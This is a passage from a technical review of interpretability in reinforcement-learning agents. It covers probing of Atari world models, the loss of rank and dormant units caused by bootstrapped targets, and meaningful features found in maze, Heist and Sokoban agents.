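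*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent's memory must retain from past observations, rather than what can be inferred from its policy. Past observations matter when one screen leaves out something the agent needs, such as the speed of the ball. But even if the memory must contain that information, a person may not be able to find it in a unit or a direction.

### Probing two world models

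A world model trained to predict the next screen has thousands of outputs, one for each pixel or small patch, so it should be much less able to merge states than a value function is. In the short paper *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested what two such networks represent in Breakout and Pong.

IRIS first compresses each screen into 16 tokens, arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and chosen from a list of 512. A ten-layer transformer then predicts the tokens of the next screen. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step to produce a screen. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, with connections that let fine detail skip it.

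Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 screens of each game, took the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and trained a linear probe with a ridge penalty on each layer. The table gives $R^2$ for Breakout, using the best layer of each world model.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
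| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The nearly perfect scores for the paddle are weak evidence that the world models learned anything, since a probe on raw pixels scored 0.9989. The same is true of the game score. Only the ball results could be evidence of learning. In Pong, the ball was easier to decode, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang suggests this is because Pong's screen is simpler and has no bricks.

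But the negative scores in the table cast doubt on the comparison. An $R^2$ of −1.31 means that the squared error was 2.31 times that of always predicting the average. A suitable penalty should prevent such a large error even on useless inputs, by shrinking the probe's weights until it predicts roughly the average. If the pixel probe received all three colour values of a 64 × 64 screen, it had 12,288 weights to fit from at most 10,000 screens, so it may have overfitted. With a stronger penalty, it might have located the ball.

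The untrained network's score of −1.14 for the paddle suggests a problem with the control rather than a complete loss of information. The paddle's position is easy to read from the pixels, and random layers usually preserve some of that information. Many positions could be decoded from Anand and colleagues' untrained networks. Zhang also does not report whether screens from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. Such overlap would raise the world models' scores.

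Predicting the future seems to have added little to the features in IRIS. Probes of the part that compresses single screens already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer improved this by 0.02. Zhang suggests that the compressor locates objects while the transformer works out how they move. The probes could not test this because they were trained to predict positions in single screens, not the ball's speed.

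In DIAMOND, the ball was easiest to decode at the bottleneck. In one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, but a small neural network used as a probe scored 0.91. That layer carried information about the ball in a form that the linear probe could not decode, so a low linear score alone is weak evidence that a variable is missing.

Neither network represented the ball's height in Breakout very well, although the ball matters most to the player. This is probably because the ball covers very few pixels, which is the reason Anand and colleagues gave for small objects in general. When Zhang replaced the 16 tokens of IRIS one at a time, replacing the token that covered the score and some of the bricks had the greatest effect. A network must make many distinctions to predict a whole screen, but the loss does not weight them by their importance to the game.

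Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the directions found by the probes. Zhang shifted the activations in the middle of the transformer along a probe's direction and measured how much the probabilities of the next tokens changed. The size of the change correlated with the size of the shift at about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. At the largest shift reported, the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as the ball's.

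Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, but larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more than smaller ones, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures how much the predictions changed but not what changed in them. If IRIS uses a direction to represent the ball's position, shifting the activations along it should move the ball in the predicted screen without moving the paddle or bricks.

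### Extra predictions during training

World models like these are separate from the policy, but an agent can also make extra predictions with the same layers it uses to choose actions. Training adds the loss for these predictions, called an auxiliary loss, to the usual loss. In principle, the auxiliary loss could force the agent to represent differences between states that its value function would treat as the same.

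Most of the evidence comes from game scores. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) cites the earlier methods UNREAL, SPR and EfficientZero as showing that auxiliary losses help when rewards are sparse or let an agent learn from less experience. Haile's own experiment uses MuZero, a Google DeepMind agent that learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and the policy, not screens, so it can discard anything that does not affect those predictions.

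Haile trained MuZero on Skyjo, a card game in which each player has 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. The new version had two additional outputs, which predicted each player's chance of winning and final rank. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{winner}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

Over training, $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.25. At its best, the new version won 75.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero. It also won 72% of games against simple hand-written opponents, compared with 47% for ordinary MuZero. But it did worse than ordinary MuZero early in training.

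Haile suggests that the extra predictions made the agent retain more information about hidden cards and opponents. But the new version also received information about which player's position it was evaluating, which may account for some of the improvement. Winning more games is also not direct evidence of better features. A clearer test would be to train agents that differ only in whether they have the two outputs, then use probes to compare how well each represents the opponents' positions.

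Contrastive training did better in Anand and colleagues' probe tests, but the contrastive networks had not learned to play. The results therefore do not show how the same loss would affect the features of an agent that is also learning from reward.

Frandsen and Ge (2020), in *Extracting Latent State Representations with Linear Dynamics from Rich Observations*, give a theoretical reason to expect better features from one kind of auxiliary prediction. A network sees the situation before and after an action and has to work out what the action was. In their simplest model, the observation $x$ contains a few latent variables that follow a linear rule, along with other information that does not. If $u_0$ is the action, then

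$$u_0 = B^{+}x_1 - B^{+}A\,x_0$$

where $A$ describes how the latent variables change on their own and $B$ how the action changes them. The matrix $B^{+}$ undoes $B$ and ignores the other information. A linear model trained to predict actions can therefore learn which directions in the observation matter. Frandsen and Ge prove that predicting the last action in sequences of different lengths recovers all the latent variables, provided that, among other conditions, each one eventually helps to identify an action.

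That condition can fail in a simple system. Suppose a push adds to a puck's velocity, and the puck's position then changes by its old velocity at each step. The push equals the change in velocity, so a network can predict the push perfectly without representing the position. If a spring also pulls the puck towards the centre, the change in velocity depends on the position too, so the network also needs the position to predict the push.

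## How changing targets degrade an agent's features

The previous arguments about labels and rewards assume that training brings a network close to its targets. A classifier's targets stay fixed, but an agent that learns values has to fit targets that keep changing. If fitting changing targets damages the network, the agent could lack a feature its task requires.

### Why the targets move

DQN training moves the estimate $Q_\theta(s, a)$, for action $a$ in state $s$, towards the target

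$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them that the training procedure updates from time to time. The target therefore includes the network's own estimate, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of three squares and gets a reward of 1 for leaving the last one. If the network initially estimates 0 everywhere, the targets for the three squares are 0, 0 and 1. After the network fits these and the copy is updated to match, the targets become 0, 0.99 and 1 (with $\gamma = 0.99$). After another round, they become 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The first square looks the same throughout, but its target rises from 0 to 0.98.

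In PPO, the value function estimates the return of the current policy, so the correct estimate for a screen changes whenever the policy does. The agent's data change too, because a better player reaches new parts of the game. By contrast, an ImageNet photograph labelled "leopard" keeps that label throughout training.

### Effective rank and dormant units

One measure of damage is how many directions a layer uses. Let $\Phi$ be a table of the activations in the last hidden layer, with one row per screen and one column per unit. A standard calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which is large if the activations extend far in that direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest number of directions that make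 up 99% of the total:

$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. If a layer of five units has singular values of 10, 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, the first three make up 95% of the total and the first four 99.5%, so the effective rank is 4. If further training changes them to 18, 1.85, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, the first two make up 99.25%, so the effective rank falls to 2 and the layer's activations lie close to a plane.

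Definitions vary, so ranks from different papers are not directly comparable. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) squares the singular values first, which would give 3 for the first list instead of 4. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) counts the singular values above a fixed threshold, so its measure falls to zero if all activations shrink towards zero.

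Another measure counts units that are rarely or never active. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each unit's average activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four units have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and only the last is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$.

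A unit that is zero on every input detects nothing, but with a threshold above zero, a useful detector for something rare can also count as dormant. Suppose the fourth unit had an activation of 4 when a saw was visible and 0 otherwise, and saws appeared on 2% of screens. Its average activation would be 0.08 and its score about 0.04, which is below the threshold.

### Bootstrapping and the loss of rank

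Kumar and colleagues trained DQN agents on recorded Atari games. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank of their features fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. Four times as much data did not prevent this. Agents that collected their own data lost rank sooner if they made more weight updates per step of play. Scores generally fell along with the rank.

The researchers then looked for the cause, partly in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values. The rank still fell when they started each round of training with a new random network, so continued training of the same weights could not fully explain the fall. It also fell when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns observed in play, or trained the network directly on the correct values. Kumar and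 colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to bootstrapping.

A simplified model suggests why. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, let $P$ describe how one state and action lead to the next, and let $A$ describe how training smooths the targets it fits. Each round of training then gives $Q_{k+1} = A(R + \gamma P Q_k)$. Starting from zero, the estimates after $k$ rounds are

$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R, \qquad S = \gamma P A$$

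If $S$ multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.3, the sum in brackets multiplies both by 1 after the first round, and by 1.9 and 1.3 after the second. The factors approach 10 and 1.43 as the rounds continue. The strongest directions increasingly dominate, which lowers the effective rank of the sum. Kumar and colleagues prove a result of this kind under certain assumptions about $S$.

### Losing the ability to learn new targets

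Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new targets quickly. Lyle and colleagues tested whether changing targets alone can reduce it, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with random weights assigned a number to each image, and a second network trained for a fixed time to predict these numbers. The researchers then gave the first network new random weights and continued training the second, repeating this 30 times. The error on later targets grew, especially in small networks, but networks with about a million weights got better at learning new targets.

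The researchers gave a similar test to copies of DQN, Rainbow and another value-learning agent saved at different stages of Atari training. On average, later copies were only "modestly worse" at fitting random targets in most games. Rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and not in Pong, where points are frequent. A similar drop in rank could explain why Anand and colleagues recovered so little information from their PPO agent in Montezuma's Revenge, but they did not measure its rank.

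Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN agents rose throughout training. They used CIFAR-10 photographs to test the effect of changing targets. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they shuffled the labels at intervals, with a jump at each shuffle.

They then tested the effect of changing targets separately from that of changing data. When an agent trained on a fixed set of recorded games, its number of dormant units still grew. When they also replaced its bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones, the number fell. This is good evidence that changing targets, rather than changing data, are the main cause of dormancy.

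Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agents' scores. But an agent with many dormant units was worse than a new network at learning to copy a skilled agent. Dormancy may therefore harm later learning more than current play.

### PPO agents

Moalla and colleagues found a similar decline in PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with two versions of the network for each robot task. The policy network's rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. The decline began sooner when training made more passes over each batch of data.

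In the collapsed agents, every unit in the last hidden layer was inactive. The policy then depended only on the constants in the output layer, so the agent's action probabilities didn't change from screen to screen.

PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much each action's probability can change, did not prevent this. If only one unit is still active, the network's representations of different screens differ only in that unit's activation. An update for one screen then also changes the action probabilities for all the others, including probabilities that have already reached the limit.

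These results may not apply to every PPO agent. The agents tested used small networks without normalization layers, which keep activations within a steady range, and most had separate networks for the policy and the value function. Sharing layers between the two lowered the highest ranks but helped prevent collapse in games with frequent rewards. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the collapse worse.

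### Cause or symptom

Later work weakens the case that low rank or dormancy causes agents to fail. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) tested a much wider range of training settings on recorded games, and the correlation between rank and score disappeared. Some agents with collapsed ranks played as well as the best agents from the narrower range of settings.

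In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), rank correlates positively with plasticity on some sets of learning problems and negatively on others. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), neither rank nor dormancy explains every case of plasticity loss. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), leaves open whether dormant units cause plasticity loss or merely accompany it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) raises another possible cause, that the targets grow as the agent improves.

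The damage also depends on the network's design. A larger network does not always help, although it did with handwritten digits. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large networks with all their connections developed more dormant units, while large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided this.

The damage may also be hard to see in the last hidden layer. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) compares a standard Atari network with a new design that scores higher. The two networks had similar ranks in their first and last hidden layers, but the standard one lost more rank in its deeper convolutional layers. Researchers have often found object features in such layers of game-playing agents, so measuring only the last layer could miss the damage that matters most for interpretability.

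### Repairing the network

A simple remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the weights to random values, but this also erases what those weights had learned. Sokar and colleagues proposed a more selective method, ReDo, which gives dormant units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. DQN scored higher with ReDo than with ordinary resets in 17 Atari games when it was updated more often than usual. But ReDo selects units by their average activation, so it could also erase a detector for a rare hazard, like the saw detector in the earlier example.

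Other remedies add a penalty to the training loss. Lyle and colleagues gave agents ten extra outputs and penalised those outputs for drifting from a scaled-up copy of their initial values. This tended to raise the rank and greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but slowed learning in some other games. Moalla and colleagues penalised large changes in the policy network's hidden layers between one batch and the next. Rank rose, fewer units were inactive, and performance no longer collapsed in the two Atari games where they report this result.

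Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, try to make activations vary equally in all directions. In their model, the error in a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the average squared activation in that direction. If that average is 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the network corrects errors 19 times as fast in the first. Their penalty measures activations along random directions and pushes their distribution in each one towards the same bell curve. It preserved rank and reduced dormancy on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, and raised rank in Atari agents.

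Combining remedies does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Resets combined with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable learning from bootstrapped targets rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

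### Learning values by classification

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept the bootstrapped targets but changed how the network learns them. The network outputs a probability for each of a series of value ranges, or bins, instead of a single number. The best version, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve. With bins one unit wide and a curve with a standard deviation of 0.75, a target of 3.4 becomes a probability of 0.44 for the bin centred on 3, 0.38 for 4, 0.11 for 2 and 0.07 for 5, with tiny amounts elsewhere. The network trains on these probabilities with the same kind of loss as an image classifier. Its value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the probabilities it outputs.

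Across 60 Atari games, DQN scored substantially higher with a classification loss than with squared error. A softmax output trained with squared error gave no such benefit, so the loss itself seems to matter. The advantage mostly disappeared when the network learned the value of a fixed policy from recorded games, which suggests that classification helps partly with changing targets. It also disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the games, so classification helps with noise too.

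The researchers also tested the features by freezing each trained agent's last hidden layer and training a new linear output on it, from scratch, to play the game. The features of agents trained with HL-Gauss were the most useful. The test does not show whether any of these features tracks a ball or an enemy. HL-Gauss also doesn't require the network to distinguish more states than before, since two states with the same target value get the same probabilities.

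### From damaged features to uninterpretable ones

None of these measures shows whether a person could name what an agent's features represent. A Pong agent with an effective rank of 2 might have one direction for the ball's height and another for the height of its own paddle, or two directions that each mix the ball, both paddles and the score. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to distinguish a low rank that helps an agent generalise from one that merges states the agent should separate.

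The rank of a layer's features does not determine how interpretable they are. The random rotation that removed 80% of the detected concepts from an image classifier left every singular value, and therefore the rank, unchanged. Even a high rank does not guarantee meaningful features, because a wide layer with random weights can have one without any training.

If a layer's activations lie exactly in $k$ directions, a linear probe can decode at most $k$ variables that vary independently. But the 20 to 100 directions in Kumar and colleagues' Atari agents would usually be enough for the 5 to 41 variables per game that Anand and colleagues tried to decode. Effective rank also ignores the weakest directions, which might include one for something as small as a ball. A complete collapse destroys a layer's features, but it also ruins the agent's play, so it cannot explain why agents that play well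 lack nameable features.

Evidence from other agents suggests that changing targets are not the whole explanation. The CoinRun agents were all trained with PPO, but those trained on more levels had far more interpretable features. The evolutionary Atari agents did not fit a value target, yet their first-layer filters were the least regular of all.

No published study appears to have measured rank or dormancy and also counted the features people can name in the same agents, so the link between them remains a conjecture. The closest is *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026), which trained PPO agents on Procgen games at five image resolutions. One network design accumulated inactive units, and its saliency maps were more spread out. Agents with another design did better, and at higher resolutions their maps focused more closely on important objects.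 But a saliency map cannot show that an agent has a feature for those objects, and the designs differed in other ways that could explain both results.

A more direct test would train DQN agents with and without one of these remedies, match them by score, and compare what linear probes and human raters find in each layer. The bell-curve penalty would be especially useful to test because it raises rank but could make features harder to name. A good saw detector, for example, is inactive on most screens, so its activations don't follow a bell curve.

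## Reinforcement-learning agents that do form meaningful features

Some agents trained only by reward have features that people can name and that control what the agent does. The clearest examples come from a maze game, a key-collecting game and a box-pushing puzzle. In each case, researchers changed activations inside the network and checked whether the agent then behaved as they would expect from the feature's supposed meaning. Few researchers have tried this on Atari agents.

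### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese near the top right corner, and the agents often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of these agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

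The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In 82.4% of the mazes, a simple model based on three distances correctly predicted whether it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even for a given walking distance, which suggests the agent responds to cheese it sees nearby.

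A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the screen. In 11 of them, high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. An object with a distinctive colour might activate some channels even in an untrained network, so these maps alone are weak evidence that the agent learned to track cheese.

The researchers therefore ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should affect the agent's actions only when the cheese is in different positions in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

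Next, they chose a square in the maze and set one activation at the matching place in one channel to a high value. The layer has 32,768 activations, yet changing this one often made the agent walk towards the chosen square and ignore the real cheese. To measure the effect, they calculated the typical probability of each correct step on the direct path to a square:

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}$$

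Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $t$. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Even at a steady 0.695 per step, the agent would walk ten steps without a mistake only 2.6% of the time.

Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to locate it. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

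Finally, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference from the layer's activations during play made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The difference therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese rather than how strongly the agent is drawn to it.

It is still unclear whether the CoinRun agent fails to detect a moved coin or detects it and runs past. This maze agent detects cheese in places where it never appeared during training, but sometimes goes to the corner anyway. The agent's convolutional design helps explain how it detects cheese in new places, because a detector learned in one corner also works in the others.

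### Keys in Heist

A later study examined an agent trained with PPO on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. Like the CoinRun agent, it has a network with five convolutional layers. It trained on an unlimited supply of levels. This small network did not learn the game when trained on a limited set.

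The researchers placed each key, and then the gem, at the end of the same simple maze. They found that the same channels responded to all four objects, with no separate channel for each. The channels' average activity differed between objects, but their activity rose and fell together as the agent walked, with correlations above 0.9 in the third and fourth layers. These high correlations are unsurprising, however, because the agent followed the same path each time and most of the screen was identical.

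Recordings of whole games were more informative. In some channels, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and these areas faded as it collected each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game.

To test whether these areas guide the agent, the researchers used a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and no locks. They set the activations for some arms to zero, which erased the negative areas without blocking the agent's way. The agent then went to the arm they had left unchanged, whichever objects were in the others. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The feature therefore seems to represent places the agent still has to go, rather than a particular object such as the blue key.

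Another edit worked but was harder to explain. In the cross-shaped maze, the unedited agent took the blue key first in 93% of tests. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it took the green key first in 94%. They suggest that higher activations resemble those from later in a game, when the blue key is already gone. But subtracting 5.8 instead made the agent take the red key first in 52% of tests, which this explanation does not predict. The researchers could not tell in advance which number would select which object.

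Sparse autoencoders did not find a separate feature for each object either. The network may reuse channels because its game has several targets, but it may also do so because it is smaller. It had fewer layers than the maze agent and a quarter as many channels in the layer studied. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one network.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied "model-free" agents for this game, whose designers gave them neither a world model nor a search procedure. The main network, called a DRC, has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board.

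In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent represents moves it has not yet made. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never", and their labels came from what the agent did later in the game.

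Probes that read only the 32 activations at a square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square where it will happen.

The researchers then used the probes' directions to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate first move to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

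| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly did better than random directions, but the random ones often worked in about 30% of levels. The 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without this comparison.

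Bush and colleagues made these levels by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test of a similar agent, on difficult standard levels. When the researchers edited the plan for a box, the agent followed the new direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have made the level impossible to solve. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. For the agent's own steps, the figure was only 20.7%, even though a probe predicted those steps fairly well (F1 of 0.72).

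Extra time to compute before moving improves the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Part of the benefit came from levels where the agent would otherwise have pushed its first box too early.

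The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. The planned routes grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other games. The agent therefore seems to have learned to circle to get more time to plan.

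### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that much of the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in a DRC agent's three layers and labelled 75. Twenty represent planned box movements, each in one direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will later push a box right from there. Ten represent the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions. The remaining 16 labelled channels represent the next action or the positions of objects.

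To test these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recalculate them from the current screen. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference between the two groups.

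Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. The success rate was 86.3% for the box channels and 82.5% for the box probe; it was 53.2% for the agent channels and 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent channels had a lower success rate than the box channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

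The labels are approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for the box channels, which accounts for about 44% of the variation. It was 0.48 for the channels that combine directions, slightly higher than the 0.40 for the channels the researchers could not label. They regard these correlations as lower bounds because the comparison ignores plans that the agent considered and rejected.

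The weights provide stronger evidence. Suppose a target lies several squares to the right of a box. A "right" channel first becomes active near the box and the target. The weights between neighbouring squares then activate the next square along, so the path grows from both ends until the two parts meet. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the path and cancel it.

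Taufeeque and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. In one level, they made the activations at a wall positive, and the planned route then went straight through the wall. They also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls). Four more agents, trained from different random initial weights, had similar channels and weights.

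The two papers by this group differ on whether the agent searches. The earlier one tentatively concludes that the agent does not compare whole plans by their value. The later one argues that activations work somewhat like values, because the stronger of two conflicting directions suppresses the weaker. On either view, the network has features for future moves, even though the reward did not specify those moves.

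### Clusters in Procgen agents

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that PPO agents naturally group situations by meaning. They trained agents on four Procgen games, including CoinRun and Ninja, with an added module that reduces the agent's features to two numbers and assigns each screen to one of eight clusters. One cluster in Ninja, for example, contains moments when the character walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games and mostly agreed that each cluster showed a consistent skill, with average ratings of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5.

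But the clusters may come from the module rather than from learning to play. The agent trained on a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + c\,(500\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}})$$

where $c$ rises towards 1 as the agent's score improves. The distance term encourages the two numbers to preserve the distances between the original features. Zhang and colleagues say that training on both extra terms together also makes the agent's original features cluster more densely. When they plotted the features of an ordinary PPO agent, they saw no clear clusters.

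The control was an untrained network. After training, agents switched clusters less often from one step to the next in FruitBot (11% of steps, down from 28%) and Jumper (22%, down from 58%), but hardly less often in Ninja (26.8%, down from 27.1%). This shows an effect of training in two games, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of reward from that of the module. A better test would be to fit the clusters to an ordinary PPO agent after training, mix its clips with clips from an untrained network, and ask people to rate them.

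The missing clusters do not show that ordinary PPO agents lack meaningful features. A feature for the height of a ball, for example, would vary smoothly and need not produce clusters.

### Comparison with the Atari agents

| Agent | Levels in training | Goals | Need for planning | Network | Algorithm | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 100,000 random mazes | One | Finding a route | 15 convolutional layers | PPO | Swapping and editing activations |
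| Heist | Unlimited random levels | Up to three keys and a gem | Finding routes in a fixed order | 5 convolutional layers | PPO | Probes, autoencoders, editing activations |
| Sokoban | About 900,000 generated levels | Four boxes | High, with irreversible moves | 3 convolutional layers with memory, run three times | IMPALA | Probes, editing activations and weights |
| Procgen clusters | Unlimited random levels | Usually one | Mostly low | Deep convolutional network | PPO with an added module | Clusters, human ratings |
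| Atari | One game with little variation | Depends on the game | Low in Pong, high in Montezuma's Revenge | Usually 3 convolutional layers and a fully connected one | DQN, Rainbow, PPO, evolution and others | Visualization, probes, saliency maps, autoencoders |

The maze, Heist and Sokoban agents all trained on highly varied levels, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. But unlike the CoinRun experiment, these studies did not compare the features of agents trained on few levels with those of agents trained on many, so they do not test the hypothesis.

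The maze agent best supports the explanation based on task relevance. Its cheese could be in any free square of a 5 × 5 region, so going to the corner was not always enough. The Heist agent also supports it, because its clearest feature marks where it still has to go. The Sokoban agent needs to look ahead, and it formed features for moves many steps in the future.

All three agents are evidence against the idea that reward carries too little information for meaningful features to form. Changing targets do not always prevent these features either, since PPO and IMPALA both train on changing targets. However, none of the three agents learned action values as DQN does, so DQN could still be worse at forming meaningful features.

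The Sokoban network had another advantage, because its channels line up with the board square by square, while a standard Atari network's activations don't line up with the objects in the game in this way. The plan does not depend on the DRC's memory. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also describes a network without memory, in which a probe predicted box movements with an F1 of 0.85.

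These agents show that reward can produce meaningful features, but not how often it does, because they are not a random sample. Mini and colleagues picked their network partly because mazes are easy to visualise and an agent's choices in them are easy to interpret. The Sokoban researchers picked a design already known to play better with extra time. Projects that find nothing are also less likely to be published. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

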